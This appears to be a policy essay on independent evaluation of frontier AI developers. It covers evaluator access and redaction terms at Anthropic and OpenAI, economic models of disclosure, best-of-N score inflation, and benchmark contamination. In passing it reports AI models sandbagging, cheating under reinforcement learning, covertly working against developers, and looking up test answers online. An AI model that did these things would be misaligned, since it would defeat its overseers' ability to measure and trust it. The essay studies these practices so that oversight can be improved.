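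A written safety case gives an evaluator specific claims to test. But the developer chooses those claims, so they won't cover a danger it has overlooked. OpenAI said evaluators should be able to challenge its assumptions and identify risks it had missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes letting auditors set their own criteria.

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month. They asked for control over their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. By mid-October more than 200 researchers had signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In late September several developers signed a White House accord that called for independent evaluation but didn't specify how it should work.

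In private negotiations, developers offered evaluators less freedom than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Reuters also saw an example of a contract that developers already use with some evaluation firms. It can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

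Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had previously worked with that they would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

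These accounts are partly compatible, because a company can give up control over an evaluator's conclusions and still insist on removing the evidence for them. Anthropic treats new evaluators differently and decides when they have earned more freedom, which gives them a reason to be agreeable. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

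### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows evaluators much more than it shows the public, and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

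Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information, and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

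METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

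SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. For now, Anthropic could block a critical review from SecureBio, but not one from METR.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Like the examiners, METR sees the company's internal affairs. But a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR, and METR has no regulator's backing.

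### What METR could publish in November

METR's next major report on Anthropic showed how much a developer can redact without changing the conclusions. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing, as well as results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

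METR's work for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was separate from the embedded programme and had broader redaction terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The report states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

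Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons may be sincere, but they are hard to separate because anything that helps a rival go faster also costs Anthropic money. The company had a lot at stake commercially, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

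METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The comparison required access to the private material, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

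But readers have to trust METR on much of the rest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued against this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier. She thinks "verifying" and "auditing" are premature terms, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If experts can reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, one group's verdict isn't enough, and others need to see the evidence.

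The November report supports her argument. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR had also changed its mind several times during the assessment about what might slow progress. An outside specialist might have reached a different estimate from the same data, but can't try because the evidence is redacted.

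Instead of publishing everything, Anthropic could show the same data to a second evaluator in confidence and let it publish a separate estimate. If the two estimates differed widely, readers would learn how much the result depended on judgment without learning any trade secrets. The second evaluator would need to be independent of the first, which is difficult in such a small field.

### OpenAI's four agreements

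On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It gave each organisation a different subject and different access. The main published terms are below, with dashes marking gaps in what is known. Less is known about the Goodfire and METR terms.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Monitoring and debugging of training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further review of monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
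| Duration | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Agreed models and periods; relevant code, data and training results | "Deep access" to models and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Choice of staff | OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may speak to; Apollo can suggest some | — | — | OpenAI approves Transluce's team |
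| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | Selected ones available for testing | — | — | At least one available, but Transluce can't publish results about it |
| Appeals | — | — | — | OpenAI executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| What it may say about refusals | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm a finding | — | — | What it requested, what OpenAI declined, and the effect on its conclusions |

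Reinforcement learning, the subject of METR's first assessment, is training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. It can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR will set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within the access that OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI described both METR assessments as plans, and called the agreement on the second, which is about monitoring, preliminary.

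Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the other three agreements seem more likely to produce an independent public judgment.

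Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI and will publish two reports. One will cover what OpenAI's training rewards, and the other will cover tests, internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect a model working against it. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk, or would expose intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to enforce because a document that embarrasses the company may also contain trade secrets.

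Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the records, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence most likely to reveal something it hasn't written down.

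Transluce's terms are the most fully described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, apart from redactions and the ban on reporting results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

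The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most important restriction. If Apollo is right that serious risks can arise before release, the public won't hear from Transluce about the models that matter most. The full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly in a dispute. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise suggests giving boards the unredacted version. Senior people then can't easily claim ignorance, but the committee belongs to the organisation whose conduct is in question.

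### Is this employee-like access?

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

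If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the rules require Apollo's staff to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. This might deter an employee from making a serious complaint about safety. METR's October proposal asked for private interviews with staff.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reported. METR had said that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. The magazine also objected that OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator and had the final say on much of what evaluators could examine. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine's account of the footnote and METR's proposal doesn't depend on its opinion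 of OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

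The critics are right on the narrow question, since Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Ahmad's reply instead defends giving evaluators what they need to answer a particular question, which can be enough. For example, Apollo doesn't need the whole company's Slack messages to find out whether a training run rewarded deception.

Narrow assignments are a weaker check on the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and treats the result as if it covered the whole. Transluce could find OpenAI's alignment tests sound, and METR could find nothing alarming in the largest training run, while a smaller run that neither examined produced a dangerous model. An evaluator who could read ordinary staff discussions would be more likely to learn that the smaller run existed.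 Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better suited to finding such problems, but it depends on a single evaluator, and OpenAI's four may catch mistakes that one would miss.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and he considered the evaluators credible, but he also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

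### Reporting the conditions of an evaluation

Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as essential. Evaluators can fall back on this right when they can't publish all their evidence. If Transluce reports that OpenAI declined three requests for training records, readers don't learn what the records contain, but they know not to treat the assessment as complete. The right also gives OpenAI more reason to grant requests, because a refusal can become public.

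Such disclosures would be easier to compare if all evaluators reported the same things. The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of independent evaluators, most of them nonprofits, has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum operating conditions of evaluations. Transluce has committed to using it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has promised to meet the standard in full.

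OpenAI's statement that no standards exist is therefore only partly right. Developers and evaluators haven't agreed on rules for embedded work, but evaluators have written conditions for their work in general, and one of OpenAI's partners is using them. A developer could use such a standard in every contract, which would stop it from offering better terms to more compliant evaluators. If it doesn't, an evaluator that insists on the standard risks losing the work to one that doesn't insist.

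## What does publishing results do to a developer's incentives?

A developer that expects to publish its test results has more reason to make its models safe, because customers, rivals and regulators will react to them. But it can also end up testing less because of that expectation, and if it can choose what to publish, it has reason to pick the flattering results. The balance between these effects depends largely on whether outsiders know which tests the developer has run.

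### Why silence can look like bad news

Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, that companies will publish even mediocre results when no law requires them to. Suppose many developers have each measured their model's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true risks are spread evenly along it. Everyone knows every developer has a result. Each developer wants outsiders to think its risk is as low as possible, and it can withhold its result but can't lie about it.

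Suppose that at first only developers with a risk below 0.5 publish. Outsiders can work out that the others average 0.75. A developer with a risk of 0.6 now looks worse than it is, so it publishes too. Once everyone below 0.75 has published, the remaining developers average 0.875, and those below that average have a reason to publish. This continues until only the riskiest developer gains nothing by publishing.

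*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never buy from it again. In the paper's example, a seller has a box that might hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. By the same logic, a developer that says its model refused "over 80%" of dangerous requests should expect readers to assume a figure barely above 80%.

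Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts but not invent them. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that the missing facts are very bad. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

The argument holds only if claims are easy to communicate and verify, and the audience knows that the information exists and draws the right conclusion when it doesn't appear. Trade associations behave as if these conditions often fail. In 1998 the American restaurant industry's association fought a plan to make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades, and in 2000 a hospital association opposed compulsory reporting of serious medical errors. Most of their members would have had little to lose from disclosure if the public already treated silence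 as an admission of poor results.

Even a small harm from publishing stops the process early. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, cover the standard version, in which a company publishes only if the improvement in its image outweighs the harm. In the example with developers, suppose publishing does as much harm as looking 0.1 riskier would. Then the riskiest 20% don't publish. Their average risk is 0.9, so a developer at 0.8 would look 0.1 less risky by publishing, just enough to offset the harm. For an AI developer, the main harm may be that a rival learns something from the result or the method.

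### When outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested

A developer can stay silent about a test much more safely when outsiders can't tell whether the test was run. This is the central idea of a model that accounting researchers trace to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Dye wanted to explain why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings.

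Keep the risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, but let q be the probability that a developer has tested its model. Outsiders know q but not who has tested, and a developer that hasn't tested can't prove it. A developer with a result publishes if its risk is below some threshold t. Two kinds of developer are then silent:

- Those that didn't test make up a share 1 − q of all developers, and their average risk is ½.
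- Those that tested and got a result above t make up a share q(1 − t), and their average risk is (1 + t)/2.

Outsiders can't separate the two groups, so they judge every silent developer by the weighted average:

R = [(1 − q)·½ + q(1 − t)·(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)] = (1 − qt²) / [2(1 − qt)].

A developer whose risk is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so t = R. Multiplying out gives

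qt² − 2t + 1 = 0,

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q.

If half of developers test, t is about 0.59, and if 90% do, it is about 0.76. The table also includes two other quantities derived from the formula.

| Chance that a developer tested (q) | It publishes if its risk is below (t) | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
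|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 12% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

In this model, as more developers test, the number of hidden results at first rises, because more developers have bad results to hide. It peaks when three-quarters of developers test, then falls because silence looks increasingly suspicious. Hiding disappears only as the share of developers who test approaches 100%, since even a small chance that a silent developer didn't test gives cover to those with bad results. When 99% of developers test, about one in eleven of those who tested still stays silent.

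Outsiders could remove that protection by finding out which developers had tested, even without seeing any scores. A public register of tests, filled in before anyone knows the results, would show this, as would a binding promise to run a particular test before every release.

Bad news from another source can also lead a developer to publish a result it has withheld. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) suggests that if investors learn bad news independently and managers then release figures showing that things aren't as bad as feared, the managers were probably withholding those figures. For example, suppose a developer measures its model's risk at 0.7 when q is 0.5. It stays silent, because outsiders then estimate the risk at 0.59. If an outside evaluator shows that the risk is at least 0.65, silence would raise that estimate to 0.86,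 so the developer publishes its 0.7. Independent testing can therefore prompt developers to publish their own results as well as producing new ones, provided that the evaluator's contract lets it publish.

### A duty to publish can discourage testing

A law that makes developers publish whatever they find would make bad results harder to hide, but it could also discourage developers from looking for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows how this can happen when companies must disclose what they learn about their products' risks.

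Suppose, in the example of developers with risks from 0 to 1, that half of developers test. Suppose also that appearing to have a risk of 0 instead of 1 is worth $100 million to a developer, with the value falling evenly as apparent risk rises. When publishing is voluntary, testing is then worth about $17 million to a developer, before subtracting the cost of the test. Half of this comes from being able to hide a bad result. The other half comes from avoiding suspicion, since developers that don't test appear to have a risk of 0.59 when their average risk is 0.5.

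A duty to publish removes both gains. Outsiders will rate a developer that tests at 0.5 on average, and one that doesn't at exactly 0.5, because they know it isn't hiding a result. Testing doesn't improve a developer's image on average, so it won't pay for a test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a duty to publish reduces the value of testing but doesn't eliminate it, because a company that knows its product's risk can still set a better price. They find that society may be better off with the duty or without it. The duty lets consumers see every result that exists, but companies test more without it, so more good news reaches consumers, who then buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided.

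That benefit matters less for the most serious AI risks. Someone deciding whether a model could help make a pathogen gains little from learning that additional models are harmless if the dangerous ones stay hidden. Polinsky and Shavell also count only harm to the product's buyers, which leaves out most victims of a pathogen.

Their model also leaves out the main reason developers give for testing, which is to decide what protections an AI system needs. In the model, a company learns how risky its product is but can't make it safer. In practice, a developer that finds a weakness in its safeguards can fix it, retest and publish the better score. This makes testing worthwhile even under a duty to publish, although the benefit is smaller for flaws that are expensive to fix. A test can also protect the public even if the company never publishes the results, so a duty that discouraged such tests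 would do harm.

If companies had to compensate customers for all harm, however careful they had been, customers wouldn't need to worry about the risk. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure would then have the same effect. This doesn't hold for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. Under the more lenient rule of negligence, where a careful company pays nothing, mandatory disclosure can still discourage testing.

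An earlier paper by one of the same economists, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), gives less reason to worry about a duty to publish. Shavell concludes that people spend too much on gathering information when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is good for society. Some information helps a seller get a better price without making the product more useful, so money spent on finding it is largely wasted. A developer that runs a dozen overlapping tests in the hope of beating competitors on one of them is arguably wasting money in this way. The case for letting a developer withhold results is much stronger when the test could lead to a fix.

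Both problems shrink if the state can require the testing itself. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should make them publish all their results. Real rules control testing less precisely. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, American regulations required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A law could similarly require a biology test without specifying how hard the developer must try to draw out the model's abilities. Since low-budget tests can understate those abilities, a developer that feared the results could obey such a law and still learn very little.

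To enforce a publication requirement, the state must be able to discover that a result exists. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can, at least some of the time, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. A private auditor has no such powers. If a statute requires publication but provides no way to find hidden results, developers can still withhold bad ones, roughly as in Dye's model, where outsiders don't know whether a firm has anything to disclose.

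### Reporting the best of many scores

A developer can run a test many times, or on many versions of a model, and publish only the best score. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models using scores calculated from visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected data on about two million of these contests for *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking, or 43 counting the separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10. The academic groups had none, which suggests that the site hadn't told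 everyone about the option.

The advantage comes partly from luck. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it includes some random error. If a company submits N equally good versions and keeps the highest score, that score will on average exceed the true value by

σ × m(N),

where σ is the typical size of the error and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The site's margins of error for some models were around 21 points either way, which implies a σ of about 11. A company would then gain about 6 points from two identical versions, 17 from ten and 22 from 27, without improving anything.

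Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model with slightly different strengths. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

When the versions really differ, the company gains more, because it also learns which one the site's visitors prefer. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its maker could choose among several versions while its rival could submit only one. They are less clear about how much this choice adds. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary but about 50 points from 20 in their detailed account, and more versions can't yield a smaller gain.

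Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, and they say their experience on the site prompted the study. The site's organisers publicly disputed parts of it. The experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because it is simple and its result is about what chance would predict. Picking the better of two different versions is useful if the company then sells that version, but the site didn't guarantee that the version it ranked was the one customers could use.

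Chatbot Arena measures appeal rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to a safeguard test. Suppose a developer has ten near-identical versions of a model, each of which would refuse 90% of dangerous requests in the long run, and tests each on a fresh set of 200 requests. The highest of the ten scores will average about 93%. A reader who sees only that score will think the model lets through about 7% of dangerous requests, when it lets through 10%.

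In a test of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, a developer should report the highest score it got from a model, since even that is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Running several set-ups and reporting one in which the model did badly would mislead readers. A rule to publish "the best result" would therefore protect readers of a capability test but mislead readers of a safeguard test.

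Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score also works for both kinds of safety test. But if the developer runs the test on its own computers, nobody outside the company can count the attempts, so someone with access to its records would have to check that every score was published.

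### What developers publish

Large developers usually publish a system card for a major model, but in 2025 several cards came late or not at all. In March Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 and took more than a month to publish a card.

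The reasons that Google and OpenAI gave show why a missing card doesn't always count against a developer. A company that tests thoroughly only for its most advanced releases may have little to report about the others. But a model released without a card for this reason can still have safety problems. Anthropic later found that GPT-4.1, among other models, was too willing to help with misuse.

Broader surveys also found large gaps in what developers disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no settled norms for what developers should reveal. It listed safety practices and testing before release among the areas where information was lacking. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores companies on how much they disclose,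 reported that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the set of companies between those years, so the fall is not a reliable measure of how much disclosure changed. The range of scores in 2025 is more informative, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney each at 14.

If unravelling worked well, a company scoring 14 on the index would be worse off for disclosing so little. It might lose customers to IBM. But most people choose a model for what it can do, and the index covers subjects, such as training data, that few buyers ask about.

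By 2026 some system cards, such as GPT-6 Astra's, had become very detailed, but public reporting on tests generally remained thin. Reuel and colleagues compared the documentation of 635 AI tests with their reporting framework and found that the median test's documentation covered 10.7% of the items. Their framework is ambitious and they extracted much of the information automatically, so some tests may be better documented than this figure suggests.

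If developers committed in advance to particular tests, readers could infer more when results go unpublished. Safety frameworks are the natural place for these commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

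For a developer's incentives, the wording of the commitments matters more than the scores. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate". If a company promises a test before every release and no result appears, outsiders know that it broke the promise or is hiding the result. They can't draw either conclusion if the company promised only to consider a test. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the ratings, also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. It published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone worried about its ties to Anthropic can check them. The ratings cover what companies wrote, and a company might do more or less than it promises.

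### Do published grades change conduct?

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County are a well-known measured case, though the case turned out to be less encouraging than it first seemed. In 1998 the county began giving restaurants letter grades, based on hygiene inspections, to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. It also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't fully explain the drop, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

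*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed the health data and could not confirm the benefit. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness in the region was bound to fall afterwards. Neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

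The separate finding that inspection scores rose is ambiguous. Restaurants may have improved on items that inspectors check but that have little effect on illness. Inspectors may also have become more generous, since one extra point could now turn a B into an A and affect a restaurant's income.

A similar gap could open up in AI safety. A developer whose refusal rate appears in every comparison will probably raise it, whether or not that makes its model harder to misuse. The restaurants also had a simpler incentive than developers do. An outside inspector graded all of them on one scale, owners couldn't swap a bad grade for a better one, and the diners who read the grades were the people who might get sick. AI customers have much less personal stake in whether a model could help a stranger attack a power grid. Published results on such risks probably need a regulator, an insurer or a large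 corporate buyer to act on them, as the regulator could in the Gujarat pollution trial.

### Alarming results as advertising

All the models of disclosure so far assume that a developer wants its AI system to look harmless. But some critics accuse developers of publishing frightening results to make their products look powerful. The accusation dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and the model got far more press coverage than it would otherwise have had.

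The claim is plausible for tests of capability, since a model that is good at hacking is probably also good at programming. If buyers care more about the programming than about the hacking, the usual order of unravelling is reversed. The developers with the most alarming scores publish first, and readers assume that those who don't publish have weak models. OpenAI would then have had both a commercial reason and a safety reason to report Astra's maximum score on the browser test.

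Marketing is a much less plausible motive for publishing failures of safeguards or honesty. OpenAI admitted that it would struggle to catch Astra underperforming on purpose, and customers have no obvious reason to pay more for a model with that problem. The result does suggest that the model is clever, but a developer could easily find a better way to show off its model's intelligence.

Publishing alarming results can also hurt a developer's business. A developer that reports a dangerous level of capability may have to add protections under its own safety framework, as OpenAI did for Astra, and these can slow a release or restrict who can use the model. Such a report also makes regulation more likely. Publishing alarming results as advertising is therefore worthwhile only if it increases sales a lot.

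An unflattering result in a system card is weak evidence of a marketing plan, because companies in other industries often publish bad news without one. According to Smith's notes, managers issue gloomy earnings forecasts more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers another explanation: uncertainty about the cost of disclosure, and not just the level of that cost, can lead companies to publish unfavourable news systematically.

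A more useful distinction is between news that discourages rivals and news that helps them. Smith explains that a company gains from announcing its own technical progress, because competitors may scale back. It loses by revealing something that makes the whole market look more attractive, because competitors will expand. On this view, a developer should publish its model's capabilities but not the methods it used to achieve them.

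Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report fit this pattern fairly well, since readers learned how much faster the company was improving its models but saw little of the best evidence. However, METR also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its own public risk report. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it would probably not have played down this result if alarming results were always good advertising.

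Nobody seems to have measured whether frightening test results increase a developer's sales. Researchers could start by comparing how often developers publish alarming capability scores with how often they publish safeguard failures. If advertising were the main motive, the capability scores should appear far more often. The comparison would require a list of all the tests each developer ran, including unreported ones.

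## What happens to a test once it has been published?

A published test usually becomes less informative over time. Its questions and answers end up in training data, and developers work towards whatever it measures. Anyone can still run the test, but a high score may then reflect a model's training on those questions and answers.

The basic arithmetic of a leak is simple. Let c be the share of items that have leaked and p the model's true score, meaning the share it would get right on items it had never seen. If the model gets every leaked item right, then

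observed score = c + (1 − c)p.

When a quarter of a test's items have leaked, a model with a true score of 0.60 gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. If c is the share of items leaked and p is the true score, the leak adds c(1 − p), so it raises weak models' scores most. In the same example, a model with a true score of 0.20 rises to 0.40, while one with 0.90 rises only to 0.925. The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the others and that the model has memorized all of them, which is rarely quite true.

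### Questions and answers in the training data

Developers get much of their training text by copying the public web, including any tests posted there. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such copies in four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers. It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in the original. It also recited 80% of GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems. DeepSeek's model recited 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8k.

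The researchers then marked every recited item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The fall shows how widely the tests had leaked, but the new scores are a poor estimate of the model's ability. On GSM8k, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%, mostly because only a fifth of the items could still count as correct. The model had solved nearly 87% of those remaining items, compared with 92% of the ones it recited. Either the model is good at school arithmetic and gained little from the leak, or many of the remaining items had leaked too and the method missed them.

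Answers can also leak without the questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that a developer who deletes exact copies of a test may leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussion in the data. Paraphrases alone can greatly inflate scores. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a fairly small model on reworded test items. Filters that look for matching strings of words missed the reworded items, and the model's performance rose to GPT-4's level.

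A test can even start out contaminated. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test built from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the answers even though nobody leaked the questions. They think this is common in law and cybersecurity too. This may have happened in OpenAI's browser test, where the company suspected that training data about old flaws had helped Astra.

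An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reported the results of a search through old test logs at CAISI. One test, Cybench, uses hacking challenges from past competitions in which the solver has to find a secret string. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 sometimes found a walkthrough online and submitted the string from it. The search found this in only 0.3% of the Cybench logs, though it may have missed some cases. Using a test published after a model was trained doesn't prevent this, because the agent can look up answers posted since then.

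### Training to the test, and choosing by the score

A developer can raise its model's score without seeing any of the test items. If a test consists of programming tasks that software marks, the developer can create thousands of similar tasks and reward its model for passing them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. It notes that Harbor, a leading platform for running tests, is also a platform for training models.

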